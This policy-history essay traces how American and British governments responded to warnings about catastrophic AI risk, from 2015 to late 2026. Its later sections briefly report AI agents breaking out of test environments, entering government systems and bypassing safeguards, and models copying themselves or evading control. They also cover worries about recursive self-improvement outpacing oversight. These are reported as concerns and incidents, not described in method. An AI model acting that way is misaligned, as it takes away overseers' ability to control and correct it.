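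Open Philanthropy was not the only donor to fund government advisers. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Ritchie and colleagues record that Schmidt also co-led a national commission that in 2021 stressed competition with China and advised caution about regulation. Donors paid for advisers with different priorities, so well-funded advisers alone were not enough to turn the government's attention to catastrophic risk.

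In Britain, the charge was about individuals. The campaign group The Citizens pointed out in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company in 2017. Byline Times (2023) asked whether Hogarth's taskforce was directing public money towards private benefit. The government answered that Hogarth himself had a responsibility to identify and address any conflicts of interest.

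Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blamed a set of fringe ideologies and said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". But those ideologies had been around for years without having this effect on a British government.

### Politicians had reasons of their own

Sunak needed an international role for Britain after Brexit, and his party was unpopular, with an election due by January 2025. If these pressures were the main reason he moved quickly, he would be expected to choose something visible that would not upset technology companies, and a summit without new rules fits well.

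Sunak may also have chosen the subject partly for diplomatic reasons. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies. The G7 published its own voluntary code for AI companies two days before the summit. White's explanation suggests that extreme risks appealed to Sunak partly because no other leader had taken them up.

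Still, Britain had wanted to lead the world in technology policy years before it focused on catastrophic risk. The House of Lords committee that proposed a summit on AI ethics in 2018 thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Three years later the technology secretary wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity" to set the global path for digital regulation, and had fewer rules in mind. The wish to lead explains why Britain wanted an AI summit, but in earlier years that wish had been tied to ethics and deregulation rather than catastrophic risk.

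The American equivalent was regret about social media. Senators held hearings early and asked for the things they wished they had demanded from the platforms, as we would expect if regret drove them. Most of the senators who spoke in May brought up social media, and Blumenthal and Josh Hawley soon introduced their bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that online platforms have. Regret made the Senate quick to take up AI, but it also turned the discussion away from catastrophe and towards familiar harms.

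### Companies wanted rules they could shape

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. If companies' desire for such control was the main cause of the government response, we would expect companies to have asked for rules before officials wanted them, governments to have adopted what the companies asked for, and companies to have kept supporting rules once they became concrete.

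Some AI companies did ask for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences to the Senate in May 2023, before Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had a framework. But IBM opposed licences at the same hearing, and Nvidia's chief scientist later dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction, so the industry did not have a common plan. Lazzaro notes that five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, but nearly all of that spending came before ChatGPT's release, and it covered all the issues they lobbied on, not just AI.

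No government adopted licences. The American reporting duty applied only to models trained with more compute than small companies could afford, so it was a poor way to keep new competitors out. The licences Altman proposed might have worked better, depending on the threshold for needing one.

A different kind of capture is more plausible. Many researchers and civil society leaders thought Sunak was courting technology companies by talking about future dangers while leaving their current products alone. Phillips, who wanted much stricter control, wrote that the companies were "not keen on proper outside regulation" and preferred to evaluate their models with partners they had chosen. Because Britain relied on their goodwill, he feared they would write their own tests. The companies showed this kind of power when they refused to hand over model weights. But Phillips was describing what could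 happen after governments had taken an interest, which does not explain why they took one.

A later episode also counts against the idea that the industry generally wants rules. In May 2026 Trump called off an executive order on AI he was about to sign. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, were key in lobbying against it. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, also spoke to Trump shortly before the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. This is weak evidence about 2023, because the president and the companies in favour of rules were different then.

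### The same shock in different institutions

ChatGPT reached Washington, London and Brussels at about the same time. Each government's response depended a good deal on whose agreement it needed and what it already had to work with.

| | Who had to agree | What already existed | Result by late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Both chambers, in practice with support from both parties | Unfinished arguments about social media | Hearings, forums and a framework |
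| US president | The president, within existing law | The Defense Production Act and experts with drafts | A duty to report large training runs |
| Britain | The prime minister, with a majority in Parliament | A plan for light regulation and an old idea for a summit | A summit and a testing institute |
| European Union | Member governments and the European Parliament | A draft AI law | A broad law close to completion |

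Kingdon designed his model for the American system, where a president can raise a problem but usually needs Congress to solve it. Licensing would have needed a new law, and no policy community had spent years refining the idea before senators discussed it in May. A participant in the 2023 online discussion said they had expected opinion to shift gradually, and wished that people worried about AI had prepared more "huge asks". The reporting duty was easier to adopt because it was a smaller request and Biden could impose it under an existing law.

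Cairney and Zahariadis note that the model seems less suited to Britain, where one party can dominate Parliament. Sunak did not have to assemble a coalition to pay for a taskforce or invite foreign leaders. With his majority he could probably have passed a law on frontier AI too, so the lack of one was much more his choice than the lack of an American law was Biden's.

European lawmakers had been working on AI legislation for about five years when Sunak's summit opened. They already intended to regulate before ChatGPT was released, and they could add rules for the most capable models to a bill in progress. Tudorache said of Britain's approach that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". Sunak had acted on the risk, but Tudorache was judging governments by their legislation. By that standard Britain had done the least, although its government had talked the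 most about catastrophe.

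## What happened when officials were warned before 2023?

Officials who heard about catastrophic AI risk before 2023 usually listened, and a few agreed that somebody should monitor it, but hardly any acted. The people who warned them often asked for little. The record starts with a conversation between Elon Musk and President Barack Obama, probably in 2015, and ends with a law that President Biden signed three weeks after ChatGPT's release.

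### Obama and Musk

Musk said in 2023 that he had used his only one-to-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote his companies. Fortune (2023) notes that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, which may have been the occasion. Musk was bitter about the results, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan, "I tried for years. Nobody listened", according to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018).

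Obama had listened, though. In a 2016 *Wired* interview, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), he mentioned talking to "folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligent machines. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching. He disagreed with Musk mainly about timing. He expected general AI to take decades, if it happened at all, and trusted "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming and work out what to do. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

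### The White House reports of October 2016

Obama's science office studied the subject in some depth. In 2016 it held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It also asked for written comments and received 161.

The requests in MIRI's extracts from these comments were modest. Nick Bostrom proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to make sure people can always interrupt an AI and how to stop it from taking its objective too literally. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI scientists to learn to search for ways their own systems might fail.

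Others told the White House not to worry. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient. This is a misreading, since Bostrom's paperclip-maker needs only a goal and the ability to pursue it. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, reported that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, which was closer to regulation than anything Bostrom, Goodfellow or Critch proposed in the same extracts.

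The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described how superintelligent machines might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

They had two reasons. First, they believed general AI was at least decades away, and "very unlikely" within 20 years. Second, they believed the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some research on longer-term ones.

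The second reason supports research and hiring experts, which are useful either way, but not measures that make sense only if the danger is real and fairly close, such as licences or a pause in training. So the argument depends a good deal on the forecast, and the council's own evidence on that was mixed. It cited a survey in which half of the researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only 24 years away. Officials replied that such predictions were highly uncertain, citing a review of 95 forecasts made since 1950, most of which had put general AI about 20 years in the future.

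This was fairly close to the estimate that Holden Karnofsky, at the field's main funder, gave that year: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Someone could call a 10% chance "very unlikely" and disagree with him mainly about how seriously to take it.

### Recommendations that nobody had to follow

The council did recommend watching for general AI. A subcommittee would track milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and companies would tell the government if they expected to reach one soon. The companies' reporting would be voluntary and much more vaguely defined than the reporting duty Biden imposed seven years later. The council also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor.

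One of the suggested milestones was a system that could apply what it learned in one task to quite different ones, such as a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models were doing similar things before ChatGPT, so a government that kept checking for the milestones might have been less surprised by ChatGPT. But Obama left office three months after the report came out, and there is little public sign that anyone in the next administration kept tracking them.

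A companion document went further. In NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the federal programme that coordinates computing research included a paragraph on long-term safety. It considered software that rewrites itself and called for research on four problems:

- checking that the system still behaves as its designers originally intended
- confining it while people evaluate it
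- inferring what its users value
- giving it values that provably survive its own modifications

MIRI had worked on problems like these for years. A footnote in the plan cites a paper whose first author was Dario Amodei, who warned the Senate about biological weapons in 2023. The plan probably resembled the field's own agenda because Jason Matheny, who later founded CSET, co-chaired the task force that wrote it. The plan set out what agencies should study but gave them no money to do it.

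MIRI called the report "very promising", even though it told officials to set superintelligence aside. Safety researchers had mostly asked for research, and the government had agreed on paper that it was worth doing.

The plan also remained useful to advocates. In March 2022 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, sent comments to the White House science office. It quoted the plan's statement that building human values into AI "remains an open research area", and agreed (GCRI, 2022). The government's new edition of the plan, published in May 2023, listed existential risk from AGI among the long-term risks that remained.

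### The Senate's first AI hearing

On 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing on AI. His office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* described it as Congress's first hearing solely on the subject. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of five witnesses. Musk and Sam Altman, who then jointly chaired OpenAI, had both called advanced AI a threat to human existence, so senators might have expected to hear about that threat.

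Brockman's written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, contains no such warning. He asked for more research funding, public contests to measure progress, and government monitoring of the field. He did say that AI was moving from narrow systems to general ones, and pointed out that the internet's builders had treated security as an afterthought. He wanted people to consider AI's safety "as early as possible", but did not say what might happen if they didn't. Most of the statement is about keeping the United States ahead in AI research.

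The senators had similar priorities. The Register (2016) reported that they asked the experts how to stay ahead of other countries. They seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). Inverse reported that Bill Nelson of Florida did bring up Musk, but cited his prediction that robots would take people's jobs and leave them dependent on the government.

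This hearing is therefore poor evidence of how senators would have reacted to a warning about catastrophe. Altman was also reticent in May 2023, when Richard Blumenthal asked him directly about his worst fear.

### Musk and the governors

Musk spoke much more plainly to state governors in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. Morris (2017) described him as "unusually subdued" in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’*.

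Elon Musk told the governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He said governments usually regulate an industry only after bad things have happened, the public has protested and companies have resisted for years. Society can survive that delay with cars or drugs, which harm some people but do not threaten everyone, but he thought that waiting that long to regulate AI would be too late. He also argued that no company could slow down alone, because its competitors would crush it. A regulator could make them all pause until it was convinced that they could continue safely. Six years later, he signed a letter calling for a similar pause.

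Two governors responded very differently, according to Connecticut Public's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. He was surprised that anyone would want rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, said he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. He imagined an advanced AI shutting off a city's electricity or water. He also explained the argument about timing in his own words, saying that regulation gets harder once companies have something to lose. He suggested that governors from both parties work on the problem together.

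Both men pressed Musk to be more specific. He answered that the government first needed to understand AI better, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. Rishi Sunak said much the same in 2023, but he set up an institute to build that understanding. An NPR presenter called Musk's warning "remarkably vague". That is a little unfair, since Musk did suggest a compulsory pause, but a governor who wanted to help would not have known what to do next.

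Musk also met some of the governors privately. CBS News reported that at least three of these meetings turned to state rules on whether Tesla could sell cars directly to customers. One of the three governors was Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island, who was later responsible, as Biden's commerce secretary, for making AI companies report their training runs. She and Musk may have discussed AI as well, but her representative confirmed only the conversation about cars.

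Hickenlooper's group of governors does not seem to have led to anything. He entered the Senate in 2021 and chaired a hearing on AI transparency in September 2023.

### Clinton's private alarm

Hillary Clinton, who lost the 2016 presidential election, noted in her memoir *What Happened* (2017) that Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned of an existential threat from AI. She wrote that she came home from every campaign trip to Silicon Valley "more alarmed about this". Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall meeting in Iowa, and she wrote that maybe she should have.

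This is the most direct account from these years of a leading politician who found the worry plausible but kept it out of her speeches. Her staff presumably thought it would sound absurd, so the Overton window kept her from raising it, or at least made doing so politically risky. She went public once she was no longer running for office. Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend* takes its title from what she told a radio interviewer that November, though she was also worried about technology companies' use of personal data.

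Clinton's account has weaknesses. She wrote it after the campaign, when she had reasons to explain what she might have done differently. "The rise of the robots" could also refer to job losses. And if she had won, she might have done no more than Obama did.

### Britain from 2016 to 2021

Two British parliamentary committees examined AI but focused on problems other than catastrophic risk. The House of Commons science committee reported in October 2016, the same month as the White House. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the committee worried mainly about bias, wanted careful scrutiny of AI tools, and thought further study should come before regulation.

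The House of Lords committee of 2018 considered superintelligence and dismissed it. Its members thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and found the real risks "far more mundane". They recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making important decisions about them. They also proposed a summit on AI ethics, to be held in London by the end of 2019.

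Ritchie and colleagues treat the Bletchley summit as the eventual result of that suggestion, which is true only in a loose sense. Britain did host a summit, but it came four years late and was about the risks the committee had dismissed. None of the evidence about Sunak's decision shows that anyone had the Lords report in mind.

Boris Johnson was the first British prime minister of the period to mention the extreme risks prominently. In a 2019 speech to the United Nations, he asked whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old, or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues think the speech brought attention back to the most extreme dangers, but note that no policy immediately followed. It is hard to tell from a film joke whether a politician takes a danger seriously, because joking is also a safe way to mention something that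 might otherwise sound absurd.

The National AI Strategy, which Johnson's government published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, is better evidence. Most of it was about making Britain an "AI superpower", and its discussion of regulation dealt with bias, transparency and jobs. But ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with those of people. Towards the end, they proposed further work on catastrophic risks. These passages did not lead to rules, but existential risk from AGI appeared again in the white paper of March 2023.

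### The US security commission and the law of 2022

American attention had meanwhile moved to China. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, co-led by Eric Schmidt, and in 2021 its members warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Ritchie and colleagues record that the members also advised caution about regulation and discussed export controls to keep sensitive technology from adversaries.

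The commission's report covered some catastrophic threats from other states and terrorists. The commissioners warned that AI might help somebody engineer a deadlier disease, and urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Loss of control to the AI itself was not among their main concerns, even though one of them, Matheny, knew the subject well.

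The only statute in this record is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced it in the Senate in June 2022. Peters had been the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing in 2016. Congress added the bill to the annual defence act, which Biden signed on 23 December 2022. ChatGPT had come out by then, but after the senators wrote the bill.

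The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, and to improve the government's plans for surviving a catastrophe. It covers AI as one of several emerging technologies, alongside older dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. It places no duties on developers. The RAND Corporation carried out the assessment for the government and published it in 2024, with a chapter on AI.

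### How far each case got

The table sorts what officials did about catastrophic AI risk into the four levels of uptake (attention, acceptance, priority and binding action). A warning from a witness or visitor does not count as uptake by itself.

| Case | Response | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2015–16 | Discussed it, left it to later generations | Attention |
| White House report, 2016 | Told officials to monitor progress but not to base policy on it | Attention |
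| US research plan, 2016 | Called for research on long-term safety | Acceptance |
| Cruz's hearing, 2016 | Discussed competition, innovation and jobs | None clear |
| Commons committee, 2016 | Concentrated on bias and scrutiny | None clear |
| State governors, 2017 | One objected, one wanted to work on it | Attention; acceptance by Hickenlooper |
| Clinton, 2017 | Voiced her alarm after the campaign | Acceptance, but out of office |
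| Lords committee, 2018 | Considered superintelligence and set it aside | Attention |
| Johnson, 2019 | Mentioned it in a speech | Attention |
| US security commission, 2021 | Warned of misuse by enemies | Acceptance, for misuse |
| UK National AI Strategy, 2021 | Called the risk serious, proposed further work | Acceptance |
| US catastrophic risk law, 2022 | Ordered an assessment of many risks | Priority, for catastrophic risk in general |

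Some of these grades are debatable. The White House report could count as acceptance, because it said prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence. The 2022 law imposed duties, but only on the government, and AI was a small part of it. No reasonable regrading would count any of these responses as binding action against AI developers.

Officials more often listened politely and did nothing than dismissed the warnings outright. The Lords committee rejected the worry itself. Ducey objected to regulating something that nobody yet understood, and he could have held that view even if AI quite frightened him. Obama and Hickenlooper both engaged with the argument, but Obama thought the danger was too distant to need a policy, and Hickenlooper had no specific measure to take up.

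Warnings had small but lasting effects mostly when officials wrote them into documents that the government later had to revise or act on. The warning that met with silence in Rhode Island left little to build on. But a government has to revise a research plan, and when it does, advocates can quote the old text. A law that orders an assessment eventually produces one, even after its sponsors have left office, as Portman had by the time RAND finished.

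Most of the warnings also involved little effort. Musk was by far the most prominent person to raise the issue, but the public record shows only one private meeting with Obama and one appearance before the governors, where he had no draft law to offer. The safety researchers in 2016 were responding to a White House consultation. Brockman spoke at one Senate hearing and used it to ask for research money. The 2022 law, which got furthest, may be the exception, since getting a bill through Congress usually takes months of work with staff and committees. But one example cannot show that persistence made the difference, particularly as the law required so little of anyone outside government. In the other cases, nobody kept returning to the same officials with a specific measure, so those cases provide little evidence about what a sustained campaign could have achieved.

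## How much of the 2023 response lasted?

Britain's AI safety institute is the main part of the 2023 response that has lasted. Two Labour prime ministers have kept it since Rishi Sunak lost office in July 2024, and its budget is growing. Most of the rest has ended or changed. President Biden's requirement that companies report large training runs ended with his presidency, the international summits shifted to other subjects, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI. In autumn 2026 governments took up catastrophic risk again, with more alarm than in 2023. Some of the people involved in Britain's 2023 response helped again there.

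| 2023 commitment or plan | Fate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | Renamed the AI Security Institute, still testing models, with new money | February 2025; October 2026 |
| British access to companies' models | Continues, but still voluntary | 2026 |
| Britain to understand AI before legislating | Still no law on frontier AI, although Labour promised one in 2024 | November 2026 |
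| Further AI summits | Held in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, with less and less about extreme risks | May 2024; February 2025; February 2026 |
| Scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio | Two full editions published | January 2025; February 2026 |
| US duty to report large training runs | Revoked | 20 January 2025 |
| US AI safety institute | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a narrower job | June 2025 |
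| US screening of synthetic DNA orders | Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework | May 2025 |
| Companies' voluntary promises to the White House | Trump announced a new voluntary accord | About 1 October 2026 |
| Senate framework for licensing AI developers | Never became law | – |
| European Union's draft AI law | In force, with duties on the largest models | August 2024; August 2025 |

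### Britain kept the institute but did not pass a law

Labour promised in the 2024 election campaign to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, that it would seek to introduce appropriate legislation. No bill followed, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed legislation partly to align with the Trump administration.

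By May 2026 Labour was giving much the same answers as the Conservatives had. An MP asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether voluntary commitments were enough when leading scientists were warning of existential risks. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), Narayan pointed to existing regulations that apply to AI "at the point of use", and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots. The Conservatives' white paper of March 2023 had also relied on regulating how AI is used. Such rules do little about a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, before anyone has put it to use.

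Peter Kyle, who had called Sunak an "inaction man" in 2023 for proposing no rules, became Labour's first technology secretary. In February 2025 he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. If anything, this increased its focus on catastrophic risk, because Kyle removed the everyday harms that critics had persuaded Sunak's government to add and kept the extreme ones. Many people nonetheless took the new name as a retreat from safety.

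The AI Security Institute still studies whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, tested leading models before their release, and had priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak had put in charge of the original taskforce, still chaired the institute, and Geoffrey Irving was still its chief scientist.

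Its funding also lasted. The technology ministry's research plans gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). That kept Sunak's promise to fund the work for the rest of the decade, although inflation reduces the real value of a flat budget. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify the period this money covers. If it covers the same four years, it raises the total for those years from £240 million to £360 million.

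The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats. Most of that is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models. This is a real commitment to reducing catastrophic risk, but the credits also make a public safety body depend on two of the companies whose products worry the government.

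The institute's access to models is as fragile as it was in 2023. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Britain still had no law that could force a company to give the institute access to a model.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop a release, and recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent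 harm.

### What Donald Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Technology investors and others who opposed AI regulation had campaigned against the order, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it.

By then federal agencies had finished more than 100 of the order's tasks, and cancelling the order could not undo a completed study. The reporting duty, the one binding measure on catastrophic risk from 2023, disappeared more easily than the reports and guidance because it was useful only while companies kept reporting. The Commerce Department had proposed a formal rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to report every quarter, but had not finalised it.

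The Trump administration kept a fair amount of the 2023 agenda once it could describe the work as national security or competition rather than safety. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with regulation. Its staff were to arrange voluntary testing with companies and concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A month later, Trump's AI Action Plan called for the center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, and for federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, a requirement Biden had also wanted.

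The US government may also have gone further once, by using existing legislation to cut off an AI model because of security flaws. In a June 2026 debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said they understood that this had happened and that American companies had lost access too. This is a second-hand account from another country's parliament, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the government could still stop a model without Biden's order, though it had no regular system for deciding when to do so.

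### States and the European Union imposed duties

Binding action moved to other governments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 but signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. The law took effect in January 2026 and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

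SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, which Biden's order did not require. They must normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size, and the law gives officials no general power to block a release.

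New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He could not repeal those laws himself, so they were better protected from a change of president than Biden's order had been.

The European Union went further than either state. Its AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. The law presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice that explains these duties covers loss of control as well as chemical and biological weapons. European lawmakers began work on the Act long before ChatGPT, so only the parts about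 general-purpose models belong to the 2023 response.

### The summits after Bletchley

The first follow-up summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced stronger promises than Bletchley. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, agreed to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks from their models, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the leading American companies later published such policies. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no government could penalise it for breaking its promise.

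The emphasis moved away from safety at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. JD Vance, the US vice president, said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The final statement was mostly about access, sustainability and public benefit. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain, which had started the summits, complained that the text did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

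India hosted the next summit in Delhi in February 2026, called it the AI *Impact* Summit, and gave most of the attention to economic development and wider access to the technology. That made sense for a host whose citizens stood to gain a lot from AI and had little say over how American and Chinese companies built it. But extreme risks were now one subject among many. Bengio's scientific report lasted better than the diplomatic agenda, because work on it was ongoing and did not require leaders to agree on anything new.

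### Britain's second surge

Governments returned to the subject in the second half of 2026, this time after incidents had occurred. The Commons committee wrote that AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. In September Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten human survival within ten years. AJ Bell reported that Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, acknowledged "risks to national security" when asked in Parliament about the dangers of AI.

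More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords wanted much more than that and asked Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Ministers became somewhat more open to legislation over the next few weeks. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October the minister was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). By then Burnham had given the AI minister a seat in cabinet. On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic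 staff who had left over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of the companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*).

The largest change came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud, and they appear in the transcript Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute's directors were highly uncertain, but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also saw "significant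 limitations" in existing safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham told the MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
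- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Andy Burnham hopes to turn these into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The G20 leaders are not due in Manchester until November 2027, but Barker thought Burnham's timetable could change dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

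None of this is a law on frontier AI. The government did promise to pass a bill that toughens cybersecurity rules for services such as health, energy and water. After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible, the government said it would amend the bill to require a review of whether the new rules should cover its own services. The bill should help Britain withstand attacks, but it does not address the danger in the institute's letter, that developers themselves might lose control.

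### Trump and Congress in autumn 2026

Trump's position changed even faster, though not consistently in one direction. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. About two weeks later he invited the heads of AI companies to the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as effectively letting the industry police itself.

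On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its job is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The seniority of its members suggests that AI had become a priority for the White House, but the announcement does not show that catastrophic risk had become one.

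In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary for companies. In about two months Trump had moved from denying the danger to roughly Biden's position of July 2023, which combined promises from companies with an interest in managing the risks. Biden, however, had described the promises as a first step towards binding obligations.

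Members of Congress asked for more in 2026 than in 2023. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that lawmakers called for new rules after a researcher at Anthropic warned that AI might escape human control. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Senate leaders were working on a broader framework in September, and one dispute was whether it should override state laws like California's.

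### How the two surges compare

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A chatbot that officials could try themselves | Escaped agents, cyberattacks and warnings from company staff |
| British response | A summit, an institute and no new rules for developers | Four principles, a planned G20 agreement, more money and no frontier AI bill so far |
| US president | Voluntary promises, then a reporting duty | A voluntary accord and a task force |
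| Boldest proposal in Congress | Licences for developers | A ban on superintelligence |
| What governments could already draw on | Very little | Two testing bodies, and laws in California and the EU |

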